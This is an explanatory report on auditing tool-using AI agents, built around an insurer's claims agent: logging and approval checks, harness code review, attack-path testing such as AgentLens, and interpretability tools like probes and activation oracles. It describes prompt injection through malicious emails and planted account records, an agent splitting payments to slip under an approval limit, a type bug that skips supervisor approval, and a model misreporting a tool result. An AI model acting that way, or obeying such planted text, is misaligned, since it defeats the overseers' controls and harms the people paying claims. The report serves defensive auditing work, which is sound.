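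Many existing traces lack explicit approvals and real timestamps. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined recorded runs from three safety benchmarks and found explicit approvals in none of the 6,899 runs in the largest, 6 of 483 in the second and 2 of 571 in the third. None of the runs had real timestamps. The largest benchmark allows only one user message per run, so nobody could have approved anything. In a customer-service benchmark with more conversation, users gave explicit permission before a change in 52.5 percent of runs, so an insurer's own logs may well contain explicit approvals more often than the safety benchmarks suggest.

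They also show why the source of an account number matters. In two banking runs, the agent makes the same three calls to read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. One payment goes to a supplier listed in the transaction history, while the other goes to an account that appears only in the text of a malicious email. A rule that flagged every transfer caught 79.2 percent of successful attacks but also flagged 44.0 percent of harmless runs. Flagging only transfers to unknown payees caught 70.0 percent of successful attacks and flagged 24.0 percent of harmless runs.

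Attackers could defeat the second rule by planting a line that looked like an account record. This worked in 94 percent of the runs that the rule would otherwise have flagged, but stopped working when Kekatos and colleagues trusted only answers to lookups the agent had made. They also propose tying each approval to an exact payee and amount, so that a supervisor's approval of $14,000 for one shop does not cover a payment to another.

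The harness must also count how often the agent uses an approval. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, describe a user who approves a $500 transfer. The money goes out, but the payment system's confirmation gets lost. The agent then requests the transfer again and receives a new single-use token for the same approval, so the user pays twice. In 39.8 percent of 10,152 runs where an action's outcome was uncertain, agents proposed an equivalent action again. A permanent ledger of approvals and their uses prevented all duplicates in the tests, provided the payment system could recognize a repeated request. The protection also depends on correct tool descriptions. When Xu and colleagues labeled tools that make changes as read-only, 9,302 of 9,584 security tests ended in an unsafe action.

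Even a perfect record may not show the reasons for a payment. The model may have accepted an inflated estimate, or given the supervisor a misleading summary of the claim. The log would then contain a genuine approval of a payment that nobody should have made. The hash chain can show that someone altered an entry, but not whether the entry was true when the harness wrote it.

The same goes for two payments of $6,000 on one claim. The log shows both, but not whether the model split a bill to avoid the limit. The reason is irrelevant if the auditor only wants to know how much the insurer paid without approval, but it matters if the auditor has to judge whether the agent will make more such payments next month.

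### Transfers that move into the model

Keeping the logging code in the harness may not be enough, because the events it would log can stop happening there when models absorb the harness's functions. For example, a harness can record the hash of the encrypted item in Codex's compacted histories, but can't check whether the item still contains a supervisor's refusal. If models also take over memory and coordination, as McAteer expects, some of the other transfers may no longer happen in the harness either. Shah and Kathrotia face a version of this problem with commercial models whose servers hide the cache, where their harness can only record that the information is missing.

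Absorption leaves the record of what the agent did largely intact. However the model reaches its decision, the payment still has to go through `pay_claim`, where the harness can check and record it. But absorption can leave fewer recorded links between the information the agent used and the action it took. When Shah and Kathrotia removed such links in a test, the share of faults they could trace fell by half.

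### Limits that nobody thought to write

The main objection is that limits and logs catch only what someone thought to restrict or record. Dhuri acknowledges that the gate worked because its designer could list every forbidden request beforehand. Kekatos and colleagues tried five general rules on 483 recorded attacks. The rules missed 136 because those attacks ended in kinds of action the rules didn't cover, such as editing a spam filter or a calendar. The rules flagged only 23.6 percent of the unsafe cases on a benchmark where most of the harm was in what the agent wrote, including bad advice and leaks of private information.

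An agent handling insurance claims could do similar harm without using the payment tool, by talking claimants out of appealing or leaving difficult claims unanswered. Shah and Kathrotia cite a coding benchmark in which agents failed to do something required more often than they did something forbidden. Past records don't help much in predicting such behavior, because the agent may act differently on a new kind of claim.

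The best reply is that a company can list what the agent may do and block everything else, including actions that nobody imagined. The insurer could restrict payments to verified accounts and open claims, and cap the total that the agent can pay in a day without approval. The daily cap matters because a hundred payments of $9,900 would each pass the $10,000 check but add up to $990,000. If the cap is $50,000, an auditor who has reviewed the code knows that the agent can't pay out more than that in a day without approval, even if it behaves in a way that nobody predicted. Broad records help too, because an auditor who doesn't think to check for split bills until June can still search the payments from March.

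Strict lists also block legitimate work. The unknown-payee rule flagged about a quarter of harmless banking runs. If an insurer sent every flagged case to its supervisors, they might soon start approving payments without reading the cases. McAteer considers human attention the scarcest resource in running agents and expects companies to write policies for when an agent may interrupt someone.

The reply is strongest for agents with a few narrow tools. A coding agent with a command line can do so many things that a list of permitted commands will be either very long or very permissive. A condition like `amount > 10000` also cannot separate a fair letter denying an insurance claim from a misleading one, though the insurer can have a person read each draft or test how the model writes them.

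## What reviewing harness code can and cannot show

An insurer that relies on enforced limits and logs also relies on the code behind them, and that code can be wrong. Published measurements of code checking go back to 1976, but they are patchy for such an old practice, and nearly all of them concern programs that don't call a model.

### Ways to check code

Inspection is a formal reading of a program by a small team. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes how it worked at IBM. The participants first study the material alone. They then meet, and one of them paraphrases the program aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once, while the others look for errors. A moderator, usually from another project, records each error and stops the group from solving it on the spot. The programmer then fixes the errors, and the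 moderator checks that all of them are resolved. Sessions last two hours at most, because teams find fewer errors after that.

Modern code review is much lighter. A developer submits a change, and one or more colleagues read the changed lines when they have time, comment on them and approve the change.

Three other methods need less reading. Static analysis uses software to examine code without running it, either by searching for dangerous patterns or tracing where data can flow. Testing runs the code on chosen inputs. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a written specification.

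| Method | What a clean result means | For the insurer's approval check |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection or review | The readers noticed no error | Colleagues read `amount > 10000` and agree that it matches the policy |
| Static analysis | The tool found none of the faults it looks for | The tool can trace no other route to the payment system |
| Testing | The code worked on the inputs tried | Payments of $9,999, $10,000 and $10,001 are handled correctly |
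| Formal verification | The code meets its specification for every input, under stated assumptions | No reply from the model can cause a payment above $10,000 without a recorded approval |

Formal verification suits agents because the proof treats the model's reply as an input, so it covers every possible reply without anyone having to understand the model. But it proves only that the code meets the written specification, and two payments of $6,000 would satisfy the one in the table. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that verification tools make reviewers significantly more effective, and suggests using them more widely outside safety-critical systems.

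### How many defects reviewers find

Fagan's clearest result comes from the insurance company Aetna, where two programmers wrote a program of 4,439 statements in 1975 and teams of three to five people inspected its design and code. The inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements. Tests of individual units found another 8 per thousand, and acceptance testing and six months of use found none, so the inspections had caught 82 percent of the known errors. About half of the errors they caught were logic errors, mostly missing logic. This is encouraging for an auditor, because a missing approval check in a payment tool is an error of this kind. However, this was a single program, and the percentage leaves out any errors that went undetected through six months of use.

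Studies of modern code review seldom measure anything comparable. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) summarizes the best-known ones. At Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird found that people mainly want reviews to find defects, but that most comments concern style, small improvements and questions about intent. Monperrus, citing Sadowski and colleagues' study of Google, says developers in large organizations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours reviewing code.

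*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) uses Microsoft's experience and data to argue that reviews often miss functional problems that should block a change. It reports that only about 15 percent of reviewers' comments point to a possible defect. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* correctly objects that this isn't a detection rate. If reviewers leave 100 comments and 15 concern defects, they may have found all 15 defects in the change or 15 out of 300.

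Siy and colleagues, cited in *Does Order Matter?* (2026), found that 75 percent of the defects caught in review make code harder to maintain without breaking it. This figure has the same problem, because it doesn't count the defects reviewers miss. *Does Order Matter?* also notes that reviews of larger changes are less effective, and argues that the order in which a reviewer sees the files matters too.

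Only about 1 percent of review comments address security, according to *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review*, and developers sometimes merge code while a security concern is unresolved. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021), Paul and colleagues compared 516 reviews from the Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. These counts don't give a detection rate, because this was a case-control study, which assembles two groups in order to compare them. According to the summary in *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024), longer reviews were more likely to catch the defect, and reviewers were more likely to miss it when a change touched more directories. A harness that scatters its payment rules over many directories is therefore probably harder to review well.

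*Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) tests automated reviewers on documented defects from real projects, whereas earlier work used artificial defects planted in the code. This comes closer to measuring the true detection rate, although it can count only defects that someone eventually found. If a mature method is one with known error rates, formal inspection is somewhat mature, but everyday review is surprisingly immature for such a common practice.

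Monperrus would hand most reviewing to coding agents. When an agent has written the code, people tend to approve it because it looks right and passes its tests, and there is more of it than they can read. Monperrus offers no new data on this. A person would still have to approve high-risk changes and regulated code for which somebody must take legal responsibility, which would presumably include the insurer's payment code. Monperrus also concedes that a model may overlook the same faults as the model that wrote the code, and suggests requiring several different models to agree. But harness code appeals to auditors mainly because people can check it without trusting a model, and much of that advantage is lost if a model does the checking.

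### A bug that passed every check

In the spring of 2026, ordinary checks failed to stop a serious bug in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a March 26 change meant to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The harness was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once and then resume keeping all of it. Instead, after one long break, it discarded all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive.

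The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, two kinds of tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated display change hid it in most command-line sessions. The fix came on April 10, after 15 days.

The bug arose from the interaction between the harness, Anthropic's programming interface and the model's extended reasoning. A reviewer who saw only one of these, such as an outside auditor given just the harness, would have had little chance of finding it. When Anthropic later gave the faulty change to its automated reviewer, along with the other relevant code repositories, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

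Traces showed the symptoms more clearly. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, but it describes closely matching symptoms. The session files could show that something had changed, but only people with access to the code could find the cause.

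### What code reading reveals about agents

Rombaut's April 2026 study of 13 open-source coding agents is the most detailed example of reading harnesses as source code. Because several of the agents were still changing, Rombaut fixed each one at an exact version, then traced its main loop and compared the agents on 12 dimensions. These cover how an agent decides what to do next, how it acts on its surroundings, and how it manages limited resources such as the context window. Rombaut worked alone, using AI assistants to help navigate unfamiliar code, and checked the assistants' observations against the source. A single reader can make mistakes, but anyone can check each claim against the lines of code behind it.

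The tool counts, which range from 0 to 37, don't reliably show how much an agent can do. Aider gives its model no tools and has the user choose the files. Mini-swe-agent has only one tool, but it is a command line that can do nearly everything the other agents' tools do. The code also doesn't always contain the complete list of tools. Six of the 13 agents fix their tools at the start, but Codex rebuilds its list before each call to the model and can include tools from outside servers.

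Rombaut found seven strategies for compaction. mini-swe-agent has none and crashes when the context is full. SWE-agent drops older results by a fixed rule, which an auditor can apply by hand. Gemini CLI has a model write a summary and then prompts it to check whether anything critical is missing, and Cline lets the model choose when to compact. The auditor can at least tell from the code whether a rule or a model determines what is removed from the agent's context.

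Harnesses differ just as much in how they approve tool calls. Gemini CLI has rules that allow a tool, block it or require the user's confirmation. Codex limits access through the operating system. It also has a second model rate the risk of each tool call from 0 to 100, and blocks calls that score above 80. A reader can find that threshold in the code, but can't learn from the code what would make the model score a call above it.

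Reading code can also show that a trace is misleading. One version of an agent called Agentless replies to every edit request with the same message that the file was successfully edited, but the harness collects the requests and applies them later. Someone who had only the trace might take the message as evidence that an edit had worked.

Outside auditors can review a harness's source code only if it is published or the company cooperates. Rombaut had to leave out Claude Code, Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot Workspace because their source code was not published.

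*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines code reading with attacks on the running agent. The system first maps an agent's components and the connections between them. It marks components that resemble published vulnerabilities, has Claude Code search for other weaknesses, and notes existing defenses. It then looks for paths from something an outsider can influence, such as an uploaded file, to a sensitive operation, such as running a command. A model writes an attack for each path and works it into an ordinary-looking task of up to five turns. AgentLens runs the task to see whether the attack succeeds, and security experts review the findings.

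Lv and colleagues tried this on five popular open-source agents.

| Agent | Lines of code | Components flagged | Paths tested | Confirmed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 38,246 | 60 | 19 | 8 |
| MetaGPT | 89,012 | 83 | 12 | 6 |
| Goose | 106,905 | 303 | 12 | 12 |
| Cline | 193,577 | 58 | 16 | 8 |
| Roo-Code | 385,891 | 31 | 11 | 10 |

The 44 confirmed flaws took about 40 minutes per agent to find. The number of flagged components was a poor guide to the number of flaws, as in Goose and Roo-Code. Static analysis alone found fewer flaws than AgentLens, which found eight in Aider and 11 in Langflow, a program for building agents. Agent Audit, a static analysis tool, led to three confirmed flaws in Aider and none in Langflow, and some of its warnings were about dummy keys in test files. AgentFuzz, which sends test messages to a running agent, found three flaws in Langflow and none in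 Aider.

Nobody knows how many flaws remain in the five agents, so Lv and colleagues estimated how often AgentLens misses one by running it on a version of the agent OpenClaw with 20 known vulnerabilities. It found 15 (75 percent) and raised no false alarms. With only 20 cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53 to 89 percent. The cases were also public, so the model inside AgentLens may have seen some during training, although the same model working alone found at most two. Even with these limits, the test measures detection better than most studies of human review do.

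Twelve of the 44 flaws have public descriptions, and roughly half of those are coding faults. Roo-Code, for example, accepted patches to files outside its workspace and sent a login code over an unencrypted connection. The others involve planted text, such as instructions hidden in a README file, and cause harm only if the model acts on the text. A reviewer can see that the harness passes such text to the model without marking it as untrusted, but whether the attack works also depends on the weights.

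One flaw in Aider is that it never checks where a web address leads before fetching it. Aider asks the user to confirm, but this protects very little, because an attacker can write a README that presents an internal address of the cloud provider as documentation, and nothing warns the user. A reviewer who checked only whether Aider asks for approval would have missed this flaw.

### An agent loop, line by line

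A simplified harness for the insurer's agent could be as short as this:

```
 1  const tools = [readClaim, searchPolicy, payClaim];
 2  let history = [systemPrompt, claim.text];
 3  for (let step = 0; step < 40; step++) {
 4    if (countTokens(history) > 150000) history = await compact(history);
 5    const reply = await model.generate(history, tools);
 6    if (!reply.toolCall) return reply.text;
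 7    const { name, args } = reply.toolCall;
 8    const tool = tools.find(t => t.name === name);
 9    if (!tool) { history.push("No such tool"); continue; }
10    if (name === "pay_claim" && args.amount > 10000)
11      if (!(await askSupervisor(args))) { history.push("Refused"); continue; }
12    const result = await tool.execute(args);
13    log.write({ step, name, args, result });
14    history.push(reply, result);
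15  }
```

Line 1 defines the available tools, and line 9 rejects any request from the model for another tool. The reviewer still has to read the code for the three tools, because `searchPolicy` might change a policy.

The model sees only the history and the tool descriptions, and only lines 2, 4, 9, 11 and 14 change the history. Line 2 puts the claimant's words right after the system prompt without marking them as untrusted. A careful reviewer would object to that, and would also compare the prompt's rules with the checks in the code, since Yan found that most written security rules have no matching built-in control.

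Lines 10 and 11 force the approval, but they have a bug because nothing requires the amount to be a number. If the model writes the amount as the text "14,000", JavaScript can't convert it to a number because of the comma, so the comparison is false and the request skips the supervisor. If the payment system accepts that format, it pays out $14,000 without approval. Rejecting any amount that isn't a number would fix this. A tester might easily miss the bug, because the model may write plain numbers in every test.

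The log is also faulty, because line 13 runs only after a tool has finished. It omits payments that the supervisor refuses and payments that go out but then end in an error. An auditor who trusted the log would conclude that no supervisor had ever refused a payment.

The code determines what the model receives and what the harness can do with the reply, but the reply at line 5 comes from the weights, so reading the code cannot show what it will be. If `compact` uses a model to write its summary, the same is true of the summary at line 4.

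A reviewer can account for line 5 by assuming that the reply could be anything. Whatever the reply is, no unlisted tool will run, and the loop will request at most 40 replies. Once someone fixes line 10, no single payment above $10,000 will go out without a supervisor's approval. But the reviewer can't tell the insurer from this whether the agent will pay the right claims or explain a denial honestly, because the possible replies include ones that pay the wrong claim and ones that explain a denial dishonestly.

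### Beyond the call to the model

A thicker harness leaves the model fewer ways to go wrong. In Dennis and colleagues' LangGraph version of the claims procedure, the model picks only among transitions that the code permits. One decision point might look like this in simplified form:

```
graph.addEdge("intake", "coverage_review");
graph.addConditionalEdges("coverage_review", askModel,
  ["request_documents", "settlement_offer", "denial"]);
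```

The agent can't go straight from the coverage review to payment, but the code doesn't show how often the agent will deny a valid claim. If the model chooses correctly 98 percent of the time, a claim that passes through six such decisions has about an 11 percent chance of at least one wrong choice, even though the graph permits every step.

In Prometheus, another LangGraph agent in Rombaut's study, some transitions depend on stored values, such as whether the agent has reproduced a bug, rather than on querying a model directly. A reviewer then has to find out whether the value records a test result or only the model's opinion.

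Prompts are harder to review than code. In another change, on April 16, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Nothing in the wording suggests that it would make the model worse at programming, and several weeks of testing had shown no harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt one at a time. On one evaluation, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did 3 percent worse with the line, and Anthropic withdrew it on April 20.

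The effect of changing a single setting can be just as hard to judge. In March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. In its tests, medium effort produced slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, which seemed a reasonable tradeoff. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change about a month later. A reviewer comparing the two versions would have seen exactly what changed, but could not have told from that how many users would object.

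The effect of swapping one harness for another is no easier to predict. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 80 coding tasks in Anthropic's own harness and in a neutral one. The average difference was 1.25 points, well within the margin of error, but Anthropic's harness did 9.0 points worse on the 61 tasks in code repositories and 23.7 points better on the 19 contest problems. Arjmandi noticed this split only after seeing the results, so it may not hold up in a new experiment. Even if it does, someone who had read both harnesses closely would have had little reason to expect it. Arjmandi also had to correct the cost figures in an earlier version of the paper because of a fault in the study's usage records, which shows that the code that measures an agent needs reviewing too.

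### Coverage in thick and thin harnesses

Harness code covers more of an agent when its developers put more of the agent's procedure in the harness. The claims agent built in LangGraph has a thick harness, with 55 steps laid out in code. If a model had learned the same procedure in training, the harness could be thin, with just a loop around the model.

| Audit question | Thick harness | Thin harness |
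|---|---|---|
| What governs the agent's actions? | Code settles the order of steps, the tools and the forced approvals. The model chooses among permitted steps and writes the messages. | Code settles the tools and any remaining checks. The weights govern nearly everything else. |
| Will that hold in cases nobody has seen yet? | Yes, for every limit that the code enforces. The model's choices need testing. | Yes, but for far fewer limits. |
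| What did a new version change? | A comparison shows each changed step, check and prompt, but not how the model will respond. | A comparison may show nothing except the name of a new model. |

Review is strongest on the second question, where testing is weakest, because a limit in code applies to every future claim. But such limits show only what the agent can't do, and even a thick harness doesn't restrict what the agent writes to a claimant.

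A thin harness can still be safe. If the insurer's short loop kept a correct approval check and a daily cap on payments, an auditor could verify both in an afternoon, while a 55-step graph would take much longer to read. But the auditor couldn't tell from the loop whether the agent reviews coverage before it makes an offer. With a harness as thin as mini-swe-agent's, an auditor learns little even from the list of tools, because one command line can reach whatever the user's account can. The auditor would learn more from the account's permissions than from the agent's code.

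The difference is largest on the third question. When the insurer changes a step in the graph, the auditor can use the changed lines to see where to look. But if the insurer retrains the model and saves the new weights under the old file name, the harness code stays the same. The insurer could have the harness record a hash of the weights file, which would show that the model had changed but not how.

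## How weights and activations are read

When a hash shows that the insurer's model has changed, an auditor can examine its weights or its activations to investigate how. Someone who fully understood the weights could predict what the model would do with any claim, much as a reviewer can by reading `amount > 10000`. Nearly all the tools that work today read activations, which show only what the model is computing about one particular claim.

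A language model processes text in layers. For each token, it carries forward a list of several thousand numbers, which researchers call an activation vector and write as *h*. Each layer reads this vector and adds to its values. Near the start, the vector contains little more than the token's identity, and by the end it determines which token comes next. Interpretability tools usually take the vector from the middle layers, where it holds intermediate results, such as what kind of claim the text makes.

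### Linear probes

A linear probe converts an activation vector into the probability that some property is present:

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*)

Here *w* is a list of weights as long as *h*, and *w*·*h* means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The constant *b* shifts the total, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. To train a probe, researchers label a set of texts yes or no, run the model on them and save the activations. They then adjust *w* and *b*, leaving the model unchanged, until *p* is high for the yes cases and low for the others.

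Suppose that activation vectors had only three numbers, and that the insurer had trained a probe for injury claims with *w* = (2, −1, 0.5) and *b* = −1. A claim for a broken wrist produces *h* = (1.2, 0.3, 0.8):

*w*·*h* + *b* = 2.4 − 0.3 + 0.4 − 1 = 1.5, so *p* = σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82

A claim for a flooded kitchen produces *h* = (0.1, 0.9, 0.6):

*w*·*h* + *b* = 0.2 − 0.9 + 0.3 − 1 = −1.4, so *p* = σ(−1.4) ≈ 0.20

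With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags the wrist but not the kitchen. Suppose the claimant with the broken wrist adds that a supervisor has already agreed to the payment, and this shifts the activation by (1, 2, 0), to (2.2, 2.3, 0.8). The shift is larger than the distance between the wrist and kitchen activations, but *p* is still 0.82, because 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. In a real model, thousands of independent directions have no effect on the score. An auditor therefore can't use a probe for injuries to detect a false claim of approval, however clearly the activations represent it.

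A probe can also learn the wrong property, just as the insurer's model might learn to respond to injuries instead of large amounts. Even a correct probe shows only that the activations contain some information, not that the model uses it to make a decision.

Probes need little extra compute because they reuse activations the model has already computed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini. Their best probes performed about as well as a language model prompted for the same task, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the least certain 8 percent of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced errors further, though the error bars are wide.

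The main weakness the researchers found was that probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones. If a probe averages its scores over all tokens, one token that scores 5 among 999 that score −1 gives an average of about −0.99, so the probe misses a single incriminating phrase in a long file. Taking the highest score instead would catch the phrase, but one stray token could raise a false alarm. One of their designs takes the highest average over any ten neighboring tokens. None of their improvements did much against attackers who adapt to the probe.

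Anthropic has built probes into a system that blocks requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, in which a probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier. In a trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges, while an earlier version without probes had refused 0.38 percent. It also needed less than a fortieth of the computation of another design without probes. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get past the system, and none found a method that got fully detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. These figures describe the whole system, not the probe alone, and the low flag rate doesn't measure how many harmful requests got through.

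Both companies could train their probes because people can recognize and label harmful requests. The insurer would find it much harder to collect examples of its agent privately deciding to evade a limit, since the texts don't show when that happens.

### Sparse autoencoders

An auditor who hasn't thought of injuries won't train an injury probe. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, requires no labels. It is a small network that learns to describe each activation vector as a combination of a few "features" drawn from a long list, which it also learns. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

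*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ)

*ĥ* = *W*_d*f* + *b*_d

The encoder computes *f*, which gives the strength of every feature on the list. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or active to some degree. The decoder then adds up the active features, each of which is a direction in the space of activations, to produce *ĥ*, an approximation of the original. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the loss:

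*L* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ*f*ᵢ

The squared error rewards an accurate copy, while the sum penalizes the use of many features. The number λ sets the balance between them.

This tradeoff can hide information from an auditor. Suppose the SAE has an injury feature with direction (0.8, 0, 0.6), and the constants *b*ₑ and *b*_d are left out. The broken-wrist activation is (1.2, 0.3, 0.8). At a strength of 1.5, the injury feature alone gives (1.2, 0, 0.9), with a squared error of 0.10. Adding a second feature for police reports, with direction (0, 1, 0) and strength 0.3, reduces the error to 0.01. If λ is 0.1, the second feature lowers the total loss from 0.25 to 0.19, so training favors using it. If λ is 0.5, it raises the loss from 0.85 to 0.91, so training favors leaving it out. The auditor would then see no sign of the police report, although the activation contains it.

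Features also come without names, so a person or another model labels each one by reading the texts in which it is most active and guessing what they have in common. A feature labeled "injury" might really respond to any medical term, including the name of a hospital in a claimant's address. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that SAEs also have unpredictable gaps in coverage. In one example, researchers had planted a motive in a model, and chocolate in recipes was a symptom of it. An SAE trained on generic text had a feature for the symptom but none for the motive.

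Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and was disappointed with the results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team measured progress mostly by how accurately SAEs could reproduce activations with few features. Nobody knew how low the error needed to be, and it showed no sign of disappearing. The team had also predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would generalize better than ordinary probes to unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

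Nanda and colleagues still consider sparse autoencoders (SAEs) powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for. Researchers have used SAEs to uncover a model's hidden goal, and to find that models represent whether they know facts about a person or place. But when researchers already know what they want to study, Nanda and colleagues recommend collecting examples of it instead.

### Attribution graphs

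An SAE shows which features are active on a claim, but not which ones affected the decision. An attribution graph estimates those effects for one output at a time. The researcher picks a prompt and the token to explain, then uses gradients to calculate how much a small change in each feature would raise or lower later features and the chosen token's score. The resulting diagram has arrows running from the prompt, through the features, to the answer, and each arrow's strength shows the size of the effect.

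Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one on the rigged calculator, where Opus 4.6 reported 491 although the tool had returned 492. Features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model read the problem, so it had worked out the answer before it called the tool. This early answer influenced its reply more than the tool's result did, which gives a fairly innocent reason for the model's choice.

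Such a graph can mislead in several ways. Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, and a large change may have a different effect. Anything the SAE failed to copy is missing from the features, so it can't appear among the causes. Switching a feature off is one way to check its effect, but Nanda and colleagues warn of "self-repair", in which other parts of a model compensate for the missing one and make it look unimportant. A graph also explains only one output. If it showed that an injury led the insurer's agent to ask for approval of one $14,000 claim, the auditor still wouldn't know whether the agent would ask for approval of a claim for a flooded kitchen.

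Graphs and SAE features also take expertise to interpret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that these tools "don't speak for themselves", and the company has put much of its recent effort into methods that produce text.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by giving a copy of the model some extra training. The prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, software adds the activation *v* that the auditor wants to understand to the oracle's own activation *h* at each placeholder:

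*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

Dividing *v* by its length and multiplying by the length of *h* scales the added vector to the size the oracle normally handles. The oracle then writes its answer as it would for any other prompt.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. Some asked about instructions that the other model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest asked the oracle to predict the words before or after the point where the activation came from. Training took 10 hours of processor time for an eight-billion-parameter model and 90 hours for a 70-billion-parameter model, so it is practical for an auditor with access to the weights.

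An activation oracle's answers are easy to read, but wrong ones are also easy to believe. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) describes three common problems. Oracles invent details, give answers too vague to check, and can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and guess from that text. In the last case, the auditor learns nothing that the transcript didn't already show.

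Even a plain "no" can be misleading. On a test for flattery, one oracle was right only 50 percent of the time, no better than chance, because it tended to answer "no" to everything. But given one example with flattery and one without, it would assign "yes" a higher probability for the one with flattery 83 percent of the time. An auditor should therefore compare probabilities across many cases and put little weight on any single answer.

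Repeating the question also helps. In a task where the oracle had to name a secret word that a model was hiding, single answers were right 46.6 percent of the time. Bauer and colleagues asked ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. The kept answers were right 94.3 percent of the time, but only 19.4 percent of cases produced one. Out of 100 questions, an auditor would get about 18 correct answers, one wrong answer and no answer to the other 81.

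The wording of a question can also suggest an answer to the oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording raised or lowered their oracles' scores by about 10 points. When they asked one oracle why a model had given an answer about bypassing electronic locks, it confidently gave an explanation about memorable brand names that had nothing to do with the case. If the insurer's auditor asked, "Did the agent request approval because of the injury?", the oracle could answer yes simply because the question made that reason sound plausible.

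### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues designed the natural language autoencoder, the tool that they used to look for unspoken test awareness, so that the auditor doesn't have to ask anything. Like an SAE, it compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a short text. One language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description *z* of it. Another, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the average error:

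*L* = average of ‖*h* − reconstruction from *z*‖²

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. At first, the verbalizer's output is nonsense, because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and guess what a model would be thinking about at the end of each one, then trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that the reconstructor can turn back into the original activation.

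The finished tools captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations, up from 30 to 40 percent after the initial training on guesses. The rest is missing from the text and could include the detail an auditor needs. A good score also does not prove that a description is true, because the training rewards descriptions only for how well they work for the reconstructor. In principle, the two models could develop a private code. The researchers checked for this by paraphrasing descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their parts. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

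Unprompted descriptions helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message written in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before any plausible hint of it in the message, as if the model had inferred that the user's native language was Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. An auditor using a probe or an oracle would have had to think of asking about the user's native language.

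But the descriptions also contain false details. For a passage about Korean history, the verbalizer named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that false claims about the text occur at a "substantial" rate, and that further training doesn't reduce it. Claims about the general theme are right more often than specific ones, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighboring tokens. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

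All of these checks compare the descriptions with the text that the model was reading. No one has a similar record of what the model was thinking, so the error rate for descriptions of its thinking, which matters most to an auditor, is unknown. The best available evidence comes from changing a description and seeing whether the model's behavior changes with it. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. When they instead replaced the model's activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, the rhyme didn't change. The description evidently captured only part of the model's plan.

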